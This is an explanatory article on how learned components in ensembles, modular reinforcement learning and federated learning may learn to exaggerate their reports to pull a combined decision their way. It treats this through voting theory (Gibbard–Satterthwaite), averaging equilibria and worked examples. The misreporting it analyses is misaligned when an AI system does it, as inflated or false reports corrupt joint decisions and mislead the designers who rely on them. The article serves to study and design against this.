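# Strategic exaggeration by learned components whose outputs are combined

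## Learned components, combination rules and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Many machine-learning systems make decisions by combining the outputs of several learned parts. The best-known example is the ensemble, in which several models learn the same task and the designer averages their predictions or puts them to a vote. Designers do this because the group is usually more accurate and more stable than any one member. Other systems divide the work, as in modular reinforcement learning, where each part learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward for its own goal. Another procedure then turns the parts' conflicting outputs into a single action.

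Systems that combine the outputs of learned components can suffer from strategic exaggeration. If training rewards a component for pulling the joint decision its way, the component may learn to overstate how good its favoured option is, how confident it is, or how much it would bid. Economists and political theorists have long studied the same problem among people, mostly as tactical voting, and their central result is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s. Roughly, no acceptable voting rule over three or more options can guarantee that an honest vote is always a voter's best vote. How much the theorem matters for learned components is less obvious than it may seem.

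### Components, reports and rules

Here, a component is a learned part whose output a system combines with other parts' outputs to make one decision. A component's report is the output it submits to be combined, which may be a value estimate, a ranking, a vote, a confidence score or a bid. The combination rule is the function that turns the reports into the decision.

*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) uses a toy world to show why a designer might divide a learner into components. A rabbit on a five-by-five grid has to find food and avoid a wolf, and it can move in one of four directions each turn. A single learner has to track the positions of the rabbit, the food and the wolf together, which makes 15,625 possible states. Two components, one for food and one for the wolf, need only 625 states each. The food component receives a reward of 1.0 when the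 rabbit eats and -0.1 on every step without a meal. The wolf component receives -1.0 when the wolf catches the rabbit and 0.1 on every other step. Both components learn simultaneously from the same moves, but each receives only its own reward.

Components of this kind usually store what they learn as Q-values. A Q-value is a component's estimate of the total future reward it will receive if the system takes a given action in a given state. Saying that a component "prefers" one action to another, or "gains" from a decision, means that its own expected reward is higher. A report is truthful if it matches the component's own best estimate or true preference.

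The common combination rules are these:

- Average or sum: add up the reports for each action and take the action with the highest total.
- Largest report wins: find the single highest value that any component has reported, and take the action it belongs to.
- Median: put the reports in order of size and take the middle one.
- Vote: let each component name its favourite action, or rank them all, and take the action with the most votes or points.
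- Random draw: pick one component at random and take the action it prefers.

*Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory* (Chourasia and Singla, 2019) proves that several established ensemble algorithms coincide with known voting rules when the ensemble's members are treated as voters, the actions as candidates and the Q-values as ballots. Majority Voting Q-learning is plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins. Rank Voting Q-learning is the Borda count, in which each voter ranks all the options and the ranks are converted into points. Bootstrapped Q-learning, which gives one randomly chosen member control for a whole episode, is a lottery over ballots. Theorems about voting rules therefore apply to these algorithms, at least as statements about the rules.

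Designers of modular systems have tended to combine components by adding their Q-values. Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, review alternatives that give one component full control at each step, such as the one with the highest Q-value or the one that would lose most if its top-ranked action were not taken. These rules tend to miss compromise actions, which no component ranks first but which are acceptable to all of them, while adding the Q-values finds such actions.

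### A worked example

Suppose two components, A and B, jointly choose one of three actions. A's Q-values for the actions are 10, 6 and 0, and B's are 0, 7 and 8. The system adds the values they report for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's true values | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| B's true values | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Total, both truthful | 10 | 13 | 8 |
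| Total, A reports 20 for left | 20 | 13 | 8 |

With truthful reports, the middle action wins as a compromise that gives A 6 and B 7, the highest combined value of any action. If A reports 20 instead of 10 for left, its favourite, and leaves its other reports unchanged, left wins with 20. A then gets 10 instead of 6, B drops from 7 to 0, and the true total falls from 13 to 10.

Any report above 13 would work as well as 20. A could also report its favourite truthfully but give the middle action 2 instead of 6, making the totals 10, 9 and 8. Or it could double all its values to 20, 12 and 0, and win by 20 to 19. Doubling preserves the order of A's values and the ratios between them, so a designer who looked at A's report on its own would find nothing odd about it. B can also gain by exaggerating. If A is truthful and B reports 14 for the right-hand action, right wins, and B gains 1 point while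 A loses 6.

### When training rewards exaggeration

The arithmetic shows that A would gain from an inflated report, but A will learn to send one only if three conditions hold. First, training must be able to change what A reports without changing what A has learned about the world. Second, training must update A on its own objective, not only on the success of the whole system. Third, that objective must depend on the combined decision, so that a different report can change A's score.

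Ordinary ensemble members fail the test. In the algorithms that Chourasia and Singla describe, every member adjusts its Q-value for an action towards the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best next action. This update scores the member for accuracy, whatever the decision was, so the member gains nothing by influencing the decision. If A learned this way and happened to report 20 for left, the system would go left and receive a reward worth 10, and the next updates would lower A's report towards 10. The sum-based modular systems are a closer call because their components have separate rewards, but each component's report is still its estimate, which the update makes more accurate.

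Things change once the report is itself an action that the component learns to choose. Say a small policy produces A's report for left, and the training algorithm adds random noise to the output to find out what works, as reinforcement learning algorithms commonly do. A starts from the truthful 10. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the report will land above 13 about 7 per cent of the time. On those occasions the system goes left and A collects 10; on all the others it collects 6. Write *r* for the average report. A's expected reward is then

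6 + 4 × P(*r* + noise > 13),

which goes up as *r* goes up. An algorithm that follows the slope of expected reward will raise *r*, and will go on raising it until the report clears 13 nearly every time, after which the slope flattens and the pressure fades.

This process involves no intention to deceive. A has no model of B, no notion of a true value that it is departing from, and no plan. Some of its reports happened to be high and were followed by higher rewards, so training made high reports more frequent. "Strategic" here means only that the inflated report persists because it moves the decision in the component's favour.

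The same three conditions can hold outside reinforcement learning. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model by sending a server updates (gradients) computed on their own data, which the server averages. *Faithful Edge Federated Learning* (2021) considers a party that multiplies every gradient it sends by a constant greater than 1. The party chooses what it sends, judges the shared model by its errors on the party's own data, and can change those errors by shifting the average. A party with unusual data, and enough of it, can gain from a fairly large multiplier. The benefit is limited because, as the multiplier grows, the party ends up with the model it could have trained alone and loses the benefit of the others' data. Since the parties choose their multipliers deliberately, this is evidence about the incentive to exaggerate, not about whether a learned component would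 learn to do so on its own.

Plain overestimation is common and can look like strategic exaggeration, but it has other causes. One is what Gupta and colleagues call the illusion of control. A component that learns by Q-learning, the standard method, values each action on the assumption that all later actions will be the best ones *for that component*. In a shared system, the other components also influence those actions, so its values come out too high. A related method called Sarsa avoids this error by learning from the actions the system really takes. Noise in the estimates can have a similar effect, since a learner that always picks the highest of several noisy values will tend to pick one that is too high by luck. Sometimes the components' units don't match. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf component's rewards by ten, to imitate a module written by a different programmer on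 a different scale, the rabbit that summed its components' values settled at a lower score than before, even though every component reported exactly what it had learned.

An inflated report of 20 does the same damage when added to the other reports whether the exaggeration is innocent or strategic, but the two need different fixes. Better estimation or a common scale will correct innocent overestimates, while strategic exaggeration will return as long as it is rewarded. In principle, an experimenter can distinguish them by cutting the link between a component's report and the decision while leaving the rest of its training unchanged. Strategic exaggeration then loses the reward that sustains it, whereas overestimates caused by noise or the illusion of control remain.

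### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

An obvious response to the example of A and B is to look for a better rule than the sum, ideally a strategyproof one, under which no component could gain by reporting untruthfully, whatever the others reported. A weaker term, incentive-compatible, also covers rules under which truthful reporting is a best choice if the others are truthful too.

In 1961, Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured that every voting procedure would sometimes reward an insincere vote, but they could prove something similar only for one class of procedures (Vlek 2009, *Allan Gibbard*). In 1973, the philosopher Allan Gibbard settled the question of whether useful strategyproof rules exist, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite did so independently in 1975.

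The theorem concerns deterministic rules that take a ranking from each component and return one action. Write *f* for the rule and *P* for a profile, which lists one ranking per component. The rule is strategyproof if, whatever rankings the others send, no component can get an action it truly ranks higher by sending a false ranking. It is dictatorial if one component's favourite among the possible outcomes always wins. In the version given in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2023), any strategyproof rule is dictatorial if there are at least three actions and each wins under some profile. Gibbard later restated his result by saying that every rule of this kind is open to manipulation, gives one voter dictatorial power, or allows at most two outcomes.

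A small vote illustrates the kind of opportunity for strategic misreporting that the theorem guarantees. Three components rank four actions, *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, and the system awards 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and none for last. Chourasia and Singla call this method Rank Voting Q-learning.

| | True ranking | Ranking when the first component misreports |
|---|---|---|
| First component | *p, q, r, s* | *p, s, r, q* |
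| Second component | *q, p, r, s* | *q, p, r, s* |
| Third component | *r, q, p, s* | *r, q, p, s* |
| Points for *p, q, r, s* | 6, 7, 5, 0 | 6, 5, 5, 2 |

If every component reports truthfully, *q* wins with 7 points. The first component's true ranking puts *p* first and *q* second. It cannot raise *p*, but if it moves *q* to last place, *p* wins with 6 points. Rankings contain no magnitudes, so a component cannot inflate a number here, but it can still gain from an untruthful report.

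*A Missing Proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018) gives a short proof that every rule has such a gap. A group of components is decisive if any action that all its members rank first wins, whatever the other components report. The proof starts with the group of all components and narrows it to a single decisive component.

First, the whole group is decisive. Take a profile in which some action *a* wins, and change the components' rankings one at a time to rankings with *a* on top. Suppose *a* stopped winning at some step. The component whose ranking had just changed would now rank *a* first, and could make *a* win again by reporting its old ranking. A strategyproof rule allows no such profitable misreport, so *a* still wins when every component ranks it first. A longer argument of the same type shows that if every component ranks either *a* or *b* first, the winner must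 be *a* or *b*.

Next, a single success is enough to make a group decisive. Suppose there is one profile in which a group *G* ranks *a* first, everybody else ranks *a* last, and *a* wins. Members of *G* can switch to other rankings with *a* on top without changing the result, for the reason already given. Outsiders can switch to any ranking without changing it either, because an outsider that could stop *a* from winning would have gained by doing so while it ranked *a* last. So *G* can always secure *a*. It can also secure any other action *b*. Let *G* rank *a* first and *b* second, while the outsiders rank some third action *c* first and *b* last. Then let the members of *G* swap *a* and *b* one at a time. The winner must always be *a* or *b*, or the member that had just swapped would gain by swapping back. After the last swap, everyone's favourite is either *b* or *c*, so the winner must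 also be *b* or *c*. It is therefore *b*, which the outsiders rank last, so by the earlier argument *G* can always secure *b*.

The last step splits a decisive group *G*. Suppose one member of *G* and all the outsiders rank *a* first and *b* last, while the rest of *G* rank *b* first and *a* last. The winner is *a* or *b*. If *b* wins, it wins even though everyone outside the rest of *G* ranks it last, so the rest of *G* is decisive without that one member. If *a* wins, further one-at-a-time changes, again with the help of *c*, lead to a profile where only that member ranks *a* first, everyone else ranks it last, and *a* still wins. That member is then decisive alone. Either way a smaller group is decisive, and repeating the split ends with a group of one, which is a dictator.

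The argument needs the third action, *c*, and breaks down without it. With two options, a plain majority vote is strategyproof and nobody dictates.

Simpkins and Isbell describe 2006 work by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas that applied Arrow's impossibility theorem, the older result about combining rankings on which Gibbard's proof depends, to modular reinforcement learning. The work treated an agent as a society of modules and listed desirable properties for a rule that combines their preferences. Among other things, the rule should handle any set of modules, respect unanimous preferences, ignore the scale of any module's Q-values, and have no dictator. The choice between two actions should also not depend on a third, which Simpkins and Isbell read as a protection against modules that report a false ordering. With three or more actions, no rule has all of these properties.

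### Numbers, messages and chance

Q-values contain more information than a ranking, but a combination rule cannot avoid the theorem by using that information to reward truthfulness. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) proves the result for game forms, of which voting by rankings is a special case. A game form is any procedure without chance in which each participant chooses an action from a specified set and the combination of actions determines the outcome. The actions can be reports of any kind, such as a vector of Q-values, a confidence, a bid, or a message in a code that only the components use.

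A report is a dominant strategy for a component if it does at least as well as any other report, whatever the other components send. Gibbard showed that a game form is dictatorial if it has three or more possible outcomes and every participant has a dominant strategy whatever its preferences. This connects to voting because, if every component had such a strategy, a designer could ask the components for rankings and submit each one's dominant report. That procedure would be a strategyproof voting rule, and with three or more possible outcomes such rules are dictatorships.

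Vlek points out that a game form does not specify which strategy is honest, so calling a game form manipulable makes no sense until someone has defined honesty. For Q-values, the natural honest report is the component's own estimate, but for a learned code there may be no honest report. In both cases, Gibbard's theorem rules out a report that a component could safely choose regardless of what the others report.

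A's best report can depend on B's even if the designer, worried about inflated numbers, allows only reports between 0 and 10. A's true values for left, middle and right are 10, 6 and 0, which fit within these limits, as do B's true values. If B reports 0, 7 and 8, A can still gain by reporting 10, 0 and 0, because the totals become 10, 7 and 8 and left wins. But suppose that in another state B reports 0, 5 and 10. A's truthful report would then give totals of 10, 11 and 10, so middle would win and A would get 6. If A reported 10, 0 and 0 instead, left and right would tie at 10, and A could expect only 5 from a coin toss between them. Without the cap, A has no best report at all, because whatever number it sends, B may have sent a larger one for another action.

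The remaining possibility is to use chance. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that turn a set of rankings into a probability for each option. Voters then have to compare lotteries, so it matters how strongly they prefer one option to another. A voter manipulates such a rule by submitting a false ranking to get a lottery with a higher expected value. Some of these rules are strategyproof, and Gibbard gave three examples, which he called unattractive. One is to draw a ballot at random and adopt its first choice. Another is to draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. The third is to toss a coin to decide which of the other two to use.

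His theorem is that every strategyproof rule is a probability mixture of rules that are either unilateral, meaning that only one participant's ballot has any effect, or duple, meaning that the outcome always comes from one fixed pair of options. Two corollaries apply when there are at least three options. If the rule must also give zero probability to any option that everyone ranks below some other option, then it is a mixture of dictatorships, called random dictatorship, which is the random draw in the list of common rules. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) states the result in this form. If the rule must never produce a lottery when there is another that everyone would prefer, then it must be a single fixed dictatorship.

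A random draw prevents either component from gaining by a false report, but it fails this last requirement. In the example of A and B, the draw picks left or right with equal probability, for an expected value of 5 to A and 4 to B. Both would do better with the middle action, which gives A 6 and B 7, but the draw never selects it because it is neither component's favourite.

Gibbard's 1977 proof covers ballots that are rankings without ties, and he noted that it fails as stated if voters may express indifference. He argued that this exception matters little, because a rule that exploited it would still behave like one of the defective mixtures whenever no voter was indifferent. Machine learning research has since used both theorems. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for instance, turns a training algorithm into a voting rule to derive a lower bound on what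 any strategyproof method must lose.

### The assumptions, applied to learned components

The theorems have few assumptions, and learned components satisfy some of them better than others. Most proposals for dealing with exaggeration drop one of these assumptions.

One of the theorem's assumptions is that the combination rule can produce at least three outcomes. The rabbit has four moves, the grid puzzles that Chourasia and Singla used have seven actions, and their corridor task has up to fifty. If the system averages its components' outputs into a steering angle or a price, the number of outcomes is effectively unlimited. If the decision is binary, such as whether to flag a transaction as fraud, a majority vote avoids the problem. But a majority vote may not be enough when the system acts repeatedly. Ten successive choices between two actions make 1,024 possible paths, and if a component's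 reward depends on the whole path, its best vote now can depend on how the others will vote later.

The theorem also assumes that the rule must work for any preferences. For a modular system this is close to a design goal, since the appeal of modules is that a programmer can plug in one that somebody else wrote. But a designer often knows something about the components' preferences. If the options lie along a line, and each component has a favourite point and values other points less the further away they are, then taking the median of the favourite points is strategyproof and has no dictator. Learned values may not have this shape, because training does not enforce it.

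The component also receives no payments, so its reward depends only on which action wins. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, makes this explicit by stating the theorem for rules "without transfers", and equates the economist's transfer with an extra term in a learner's reward. Unlike the organisers of an election, a designer who writes the reward function can add such a term at will.

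Gibbard's theorem also assumes, less visibly, that a false report has no direct consequences for whoever makes it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) examines a robot that learns what several people want by watching each of them act. The demonstration serves as the report, so a person who acts out a false preference has to live with the direct results. The paper adds these results to the demonstrator's objective, weighted by how much they matter relative to what the robot does afterwards, and shows that a large enough stake in the demonstration can avoid the theorem's impossibility result. A component that only passes a number to a combination rule faces no such consequences unless someone builds them in.

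Finally, strategic exaggeration requires components with separate aims. The members of a standard ensemble all learn from the same reward. Their rankings differ because their estimates differ, and no update rewards one member for defeating the others. Garrido-Merchán is therefore right to list majority voting in ensembles among the mechanisms that are not strategyproof, but training gives the members no incentive to exploit it. The danger grows as the aims diverge. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) studies participants who each want an accurate estimate of their own average but must share one figure that a server computes from everyone's messages. When their true averages are far apart and each participant scales its messages in the way that is best for it given what the others do, all of them end up with larger errors than if they had sent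 truthful messages.

### From a possible misreport to a learned one

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem establishes that for every rule of the relevant kind, there is some profile in which some component could gain by a false report. It does not establish how many such profiles there are, how much the component would gain, or how hard the right misreport is to find. Vlek makes this point about human voters: a scheme can be manipulable without people always being in a position to manipulate it, but nothing guarantees that they can't.

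The profiles in which a component gains by voting untruthfully can be few. Suppose three components each vote for one of three actions, with ties going to the action that comes first on a fixed list. Each component has six possible rankings of the actions, so there are 216 profiles. If two components share a first choice and vote truthfully, that action wins and the third component cannot change the result. A component can therefore gain only in the 48 profiles where all three first choices differ. In 36 of these, or one-sixth of all profiles, some component does better by voting for its second choice.

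Finding the profitable misreport may be harder still. *Policy Aggregation* (2024), which combines whole policies instead of single actions, conjectures that a result like the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem holds there too, but adds that manipulation would be difficult if the system infers each participant's rewards from its behaviour. The participant would have to behave so that the combination rule, applied to the inferred rewards, produced a policy more to its advantage. A human voter would need to work this out in advance, whereas a learned component would have to find the misreport by chance during training, often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

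A rule fails to be strategyproof if there is even one profile in which truth is not the best report. A learner, however, responds to averages over the states it meets, and if it cannot see the others' reports, it has to send much the same report against all of them. In the earlier example, with reports limited to the range from 0 to 10, A gains 4 points by sending 10, 0 and 0 when B reports 0, 7 and 8, but loses 1 point by doing so when B reports 0, 5 and 10. If A cannot tell these two cases apart, the false report earns more on average only when the first case occurs more than one time in five. Above that rate, training will tend to teach A to understate the value of the middle action. Below it, the truthful report earns more, even though the rule is just as manipulable.

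## The view that averaging rewards exaggeration

When three components take a plurality vote over three actions, an untruthful vote is beneficial in only one-sixth of the possible profiles. Averaging is far more vulnerable to misreporting. Suppose each component has a target, the output that maximizes its reward, and the system averages the components' reports. If all the reports are truthful, a component whose target is above the average gains by reporting slightly more than its target, and one whose target is below the average gains by reporting slightly less. A truthful report is best only for a component whose target equals the average or whose report is already at the limit of the allowed range. When the targets all differ, at most one of them can equal the average.

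A misreport that benefits a component is also easy to find, because it depends only on whether the output is too high or too low for that component's aim. On this view, averaging components with separate aims normally produces exaggeration.

### The Battling Influencers Game

*The Battling Influencers Game* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the argument its most general form. The paper is about people, such as advertisers or political parties competing to sway an audience, but its mathematics applies to anything that chooses a report and has a loss that depends on the combined result.

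Each component *i* chooses a report *x*ᵢ from the same set of allowed reports. The set is bounded, includes its own edge, and is convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A report can be a single number or a vector. The combination rule, which the paper calls the receiver, is a weighted sum:

*x̂* = *w*₀*x*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The weights are constants, and the first term is a fixed background influence that no component controls. A plain average has no background term and gives every component the weight 1/*n*. Component *i* has a target *t*ᵢ, and its loss is the squared distance between the output and that target, ‖*x̂* − *t*ᵢ‖². The loss depends only on the output, so a report far from the target does not in itself increase the component's loss.

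The proof rests on a single function that tracks every component's loss at once:

φ = ‖*x̂*‖² − 2(*w*₁*t*₁·*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*t*ₙ·*x*ₙ)

If one component changes its report and the others keep theirs, φ changes by exactly as much as that component's loss. The loss expands to ‖*x̂*‖² − 2*t*ᵢ·*x̂* + ‖*t*ᵢ‖². The first term also appears in φ, the last is constant, and the only part of the middle term that changes is −2*w*ᵢ*t*ᵢ·*x*ᵢ, which φ also contains. Game theorists call φ a potential function. A Nash equilibrium is a set of reports from which no single component can gain by changing its own. Because φ is convex, or bowl-shaped, the equilibria are exactly the points where φ is lowest. There is always at least one such point, and if there is more than one, there are infinitely many.

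The main theorem follows from the slope of φ with respect to component *i*'s report, which is 2*w*ᵢ(*x̂* − *t*ᵢ). If the component's equilibrium report lies strictly inside the allowed set, this slope must be zero, so the output must equal *t*ᵢ. The output cannot equal two different targets, so when the targets are all distinct, every component except at most one reports on the edge of the allowed set.

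Even a component that doesn't report an endpoint of the allowed range usually misreports its target. Suppose two components have targets 1 and 2, and their reports must lie between 0 and 6. When the reports are averaged, the first component reports 0 and the second reports 4 at equilibrium, so the average is 2. The second component's report is in the upper half of the range even though its target is in the lower half.

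The components need very little information to reach an equilibrium. Suppose they take turns, and each switches to its best response, the report that minimizes its loss given the others' current reports. Every switch lowers φ, and Wu and colleagues note that the process converges to an equilibrium even though no component learns another's target. Gradient-based training needs even less information. The slope of each component's loss with respect to its own report equals the slope of φ with respect to that report, so if all the components take small steps down their own slopes at the same time, together they descend φ.

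This result depends on training each component on the loss of the combined output, which ordinary ensembles do not do. The theorem also requires the components to have distinct targets. If they all share one target, any set of reports that averages to it is an equilibrium, including the truthful ones.

Only the edge of the allowed set stops the escalation. If two components with targets 0.2 and 0.9 can report any number, no equilibrium exists. Starting from truthful reports, the first responds with −0.5, which brings the average to 0.2. The second responds with 2.3, which brings it to 0.9, and the first then goes to −1.9. Each later response is 1.4 more extreme than the same component's previous one, while the output keeps jumping between 0.2 and 0.9.

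How much a component should exaggerate depends on the others' reports when its payoff is based on squared distance, but not when its payoff is linear. Suppose component *i* receives *t*ᵢ·*x̂*, so that its reward grows as the output moves further in the direction *t*ᵢ, as it might for a component rewarded only for speed. The others' reports then only add a constant to its payoff, and its best choice is always the allowed report that makes *w*ᵢ*t*ᵢ·*x*ᵢ largest. This extreme report is therefore a dominant strategy, but only weakly, because several reports can be equally good. For example, if the allowed set is a square and the component gains from movement to the right, every point on the right-hand side is equally good. This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem, which concerns rules that give every participant a dominant strategy under all possible preferences, because the preferences here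 are all linear.

Wu and colleagues also simulated a case in which the combination rule is not explicitly an average. Two artificial annotators each labelled 10,000 pairs of responses, usually favouring the response nearer to a chosen point between −1 and 1. A standard statistical fit then estimated a single preferred point from the pooled labels, much as developers fit a reward model to human feedback. When the annotators labelled truthfully, from points at −0.1 and 0.3, the estimate was 0.103, close to their average of 0.1. They then took turns choosing the false point that served them best. The first moved to −0.536, the second to 1, and the first to −1, after which neither could improve and the estimate was 0.024. This is evidence that a fitted model can behave like an average. It doesn't show that annotators would learn to exaggerate unprompted, because the researchers programmed them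 to search for their best responses.

### Three components on a line

A slightly larger example shows what happens to a component in the middle. Components C, D and E, with targets 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, each report a number between 0 and 1, and the system averages the reports. To make the average equal its target, a component must report three times its target, minus the sum of the other two reports. If that number is outside the range, its best response is 0 or 1, whichever is closer.

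| | C (target 0.2) | D (target 0.4) | E (target 0.9) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful reports | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C responds | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| D responds | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| E responds | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.43 |
| D responds again | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |

At this point C cannot report a lower value, E cannot report a higher one, and the output equals D's target. The equilibrium average is 0.4 instead of the truthful 0.5. D reports half its true target, which offsets E's upward pull. The output is also closer to C's target than it would be under truthful reports, and further from E's. The squared distances from the output to the three targets add up to 0.29, compared with 0.26 under truthful reports. Any move away from the truthful average raises this sum, because the mean of the true targets minimizes it.

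Renault and Trannoy (2005), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved that averaging on an interval has a single equilibrium output, even when the voters have unequal weights. When *n* voters have equal weights and vote between 0 and 1, the output is the median of their *n* targets and the *n* − 1 fixed points 1/*n*, 2/*n* and so on up to (*n* − 1)/*n*. For C, D and E, the fixed points are 1/3 and 2/3. The five numbers in order are 0.2, 1/3, 0.4, 2/3 and 0.9, so the median is 0.4, the same answer as before.

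The formula follows from counting the numbers on each side of the output. At an equilibrium, every component whose target is above the output reports 1, because otherwise it could gain by reporting more. Likewise, every component whose target is below the output reports 0. Suppose *k* targets are above the output and *m* are below. With *k* components reporting 1, the output is at least *k*/*n*, so at most *n* − 1 − *k* of the fixed points are above it. Together with the *k* targets, that makes at most *n* − 1 numbers above the output. Similarly, with *m* components reporting 0, the output is at most (*n* − *m*)/*n*, so at most *n* − 1 numbers are below it. There are 2*n* − 1 numbers in total, so the output must be the middle one.

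The equilibrium therefore uses much less information than the average appears to use. If E's target were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the truthful mean would fall from 0.5 to about 0.37, but the equilibrium output would still be 0.4. A designer could also ask for the targets and compute this median directly, and then no component would gain by misreporting.

### How far the average moves

Extreme reports do not always distort the output. Renault and Trannoy give an example with four voters of equal weight whose targets are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In equilibrium, the first two vote 0 and the last two vote 1. All four exaggerate as far as they can, but the average is 0.5, the same as if they had voted truthfully.

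The output moves when one side has more room to exaggerate than the other. Suppose three of ten components have a target of 0 and the other seven have a target of 0.7. The truthful average is 0.49. In equilibrium the seven report 1, which raises the average to 0.7, exactly their target. The other three cannot pull it back down, because their truthful report is already the lowest allowed. Averaging therefore favours components whose targets are well inside the range over components whose targets are at its ends.

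For a true average of 0.49, the output cannot move much further than this. Renault and Trannoy (2011) showed in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* that, in large populations, the equilibrium output lies between 1 − √(1 − μ) and √μ, where μ is the true average. When μ is 0.5, the output can be anywhere from about 0.29 to 0.71, a shift of at most 0.21 either way. The largest shift these limits allow is 0.25, when a true average of 0.25 or 0.75 becomes an output of 0.5. The proportional distortion can be much greater near the bottom of the range, where a true average of 0.04 can become an output of 0.2.

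Renault and Trannoy accept that people will exaggerate under averaging, but argue that a rule should be judged by its outcomes, not by whether it is strategyproof. If the true average is central, averaging keeps the output fairly central even when every voter is strategic, whereas a majority vote could land anywhere in the range. They also report that in large populations the equilibrium approaches the same output whether or not the voters know each other's targets. This matters for learned components, which often have no access to each other's reports.

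The evidence from people is mixed. France has a training tax that works like a weighted average vote, since each firm decides how to divide its payment among teaching institutions. According to Renault and Trannoy, firms typically give everything to one institution, as the theory predicts, although for a small firm this may simply be easiest. They also cite a laboratory experiment by Marchese and Montefiori, which found no strong misrepresentation and outcomes between the sincere and strategic predictions.

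### A and B with capped reports

A steering angle can be any number in a range, but many systems have to choose one of a few actions. In the earlier example, A's true values for left, middle and right are 10, 6 and 0, and B's are 0, 7 and 8. Every report must now be between 0 and 20, and the system breaks ties at random.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reports | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| B reports | 0 | 20 | 20 |
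| Total | 20 | 40 | 20 |

These reports are an equilibrium. To give left any chance of winning, A would have to withdraw all its support for the middle action and report 20, 0 and 0. All three totals would then be 20, and the random choice would give A 5.33 on average, less than the 6 it gets now. If B reported 0, 0 and 20, it would get 5 on average instead of 7. The equilibrium depends on the tie rule, because A would gain from the switch if ties always went to left.

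Truthful reports would also select the middle action, so both components have exaggerated without losing anything. But their reports no longer show how strongly each component prefers one action to another. Every report is now either 0 or 20, which in effect only marks an action as acceptable or unacceptable.

That loss can matter when the true values change. Suppose A's values are 18, 10 and 0, and B's are 0, 5 and 8. Truthful reports would add up to 18, 15 and 8, and left would win. But the reports in the table are still an equilibrium, because A would get 9.33 instead of 10 by withdrawing its support for the middle action, and B would get 4.33 instead of 5. The system takes the middle action and gives up 3 points of total value. The reports are identical in the two cases, so nobody could tell from them alone that the choice was right in one and wrong in the other.

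### Averaging directions

A designer might try to prevent exaggeration by rescaling every report to the same size. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed such a rule and found that it makes matters worse in some respects. Their case comes from the Moral Machine, an online study in which millions of people judged dilemmas for self-driving cars, such as whether to sacrifice passengers or pedestrians. Other researchers had proposed describing each participant by a preference vector, a list of weights on the features of an outcome, and averaging the vectors. The car would use the averaged weights to score each outcome and choose the higher-scoring one. Its choices depend only on the direction of the averaged vector, not its length.

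Feffer and colleagues simplify the population to two groups, a majority and a minority, and assume that everyone in a group has the same vector. Every reported vector has length 1. If pairs of outcomes are equally likely to differ in any direction, two vectors disagree on a share of pairs equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees.

Even when both groups report truthfully, averaging gives the minority less than its share. Suppose the minority is 40 per cent of the population and its vector is 60 degrees from the majority's. The averaged vector is then about 23 degrees from the majority's, and the minority prevails in 39 per cent of the cases where the two groups disagree. If their vectors are 150 degrees apart, that figure falls to 26 per cent.

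When both groups report strategically, the majority can answer any minority report with a vector that cancels the minority's influence and puts the average exactly on the majority's true direction. If the groups' true directions are 60 degrees apart, the only equilibrium has the minority reporting a direction 90 degrees from the majority's true one, while the majority leans about 42 degrees to the other side, so the average points exactly where the majority prefers. More generally, in any equilibrium where neither group randomizes its reports, the majority prevails in every disputed case.

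Sometimes there is no such equilibrium. If α is the minority's share, one exists only when the angle between the groups' true vectors is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)). For a 40 per cent minority, the limit is about 138 degrees, because a minority of this size can bring the average to within 138 degrees of its own direction whatever the majority reports. If the true vectors are 150 degrees apart, the minority can always improve on the majority's preferred direction and the majority can always restore it, so the groups never stop adjusting. Wu and colleagues' guarantee that an equilibrium exists does not apply, because vectors of length 1 form a circle, which is not a convex set, and because the rule is no longer a weighted sum once the result is rescaled.

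The model is simplified to two groups, each of which can report any direction and knows the average and each group's size. Feffer and colleagues argue that individuals would behave the same way without coordinating with their group, but they give only an informal sketch of a proof. The lesson for learned components is that putting every report on the same scale stops them from inflating a report's size, but not from exaggerating its direction.

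### Scaled gradients in federated learning

In federated learning, the parties report gradients, and a party can exaggerate by multiplying its gradient. Unlike shifting a reported number, this pulls the model towards the party's own optimum but never beyond it, because the gradient shrinks to zero as the model approaches that optimum. *Faithful Edge Federated Learning* shows that the effect is the same as giving the party's data a larger weight. In one of its examples, a party with 50 samples trains with a party that has 400. The smaller party's best multiplier is only slightly above 1 if their data are nearly alike, but infinite if the data are very different.

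*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* gives an example in which four parties jointly choose one number, *x*. The first party's loss is *x*², and the third's is 3(*x* − 2)² + 2. If every party reports its gradients truthfully, training settles at *x* = 1.25. If the first party triples its gradients, training settles at about 0.94. The first party's loss then drops from 1.56 to 0.88, the third's rises from 3.69 to 5.39, and the average loss over all four rises from 2.47 to 2.62.

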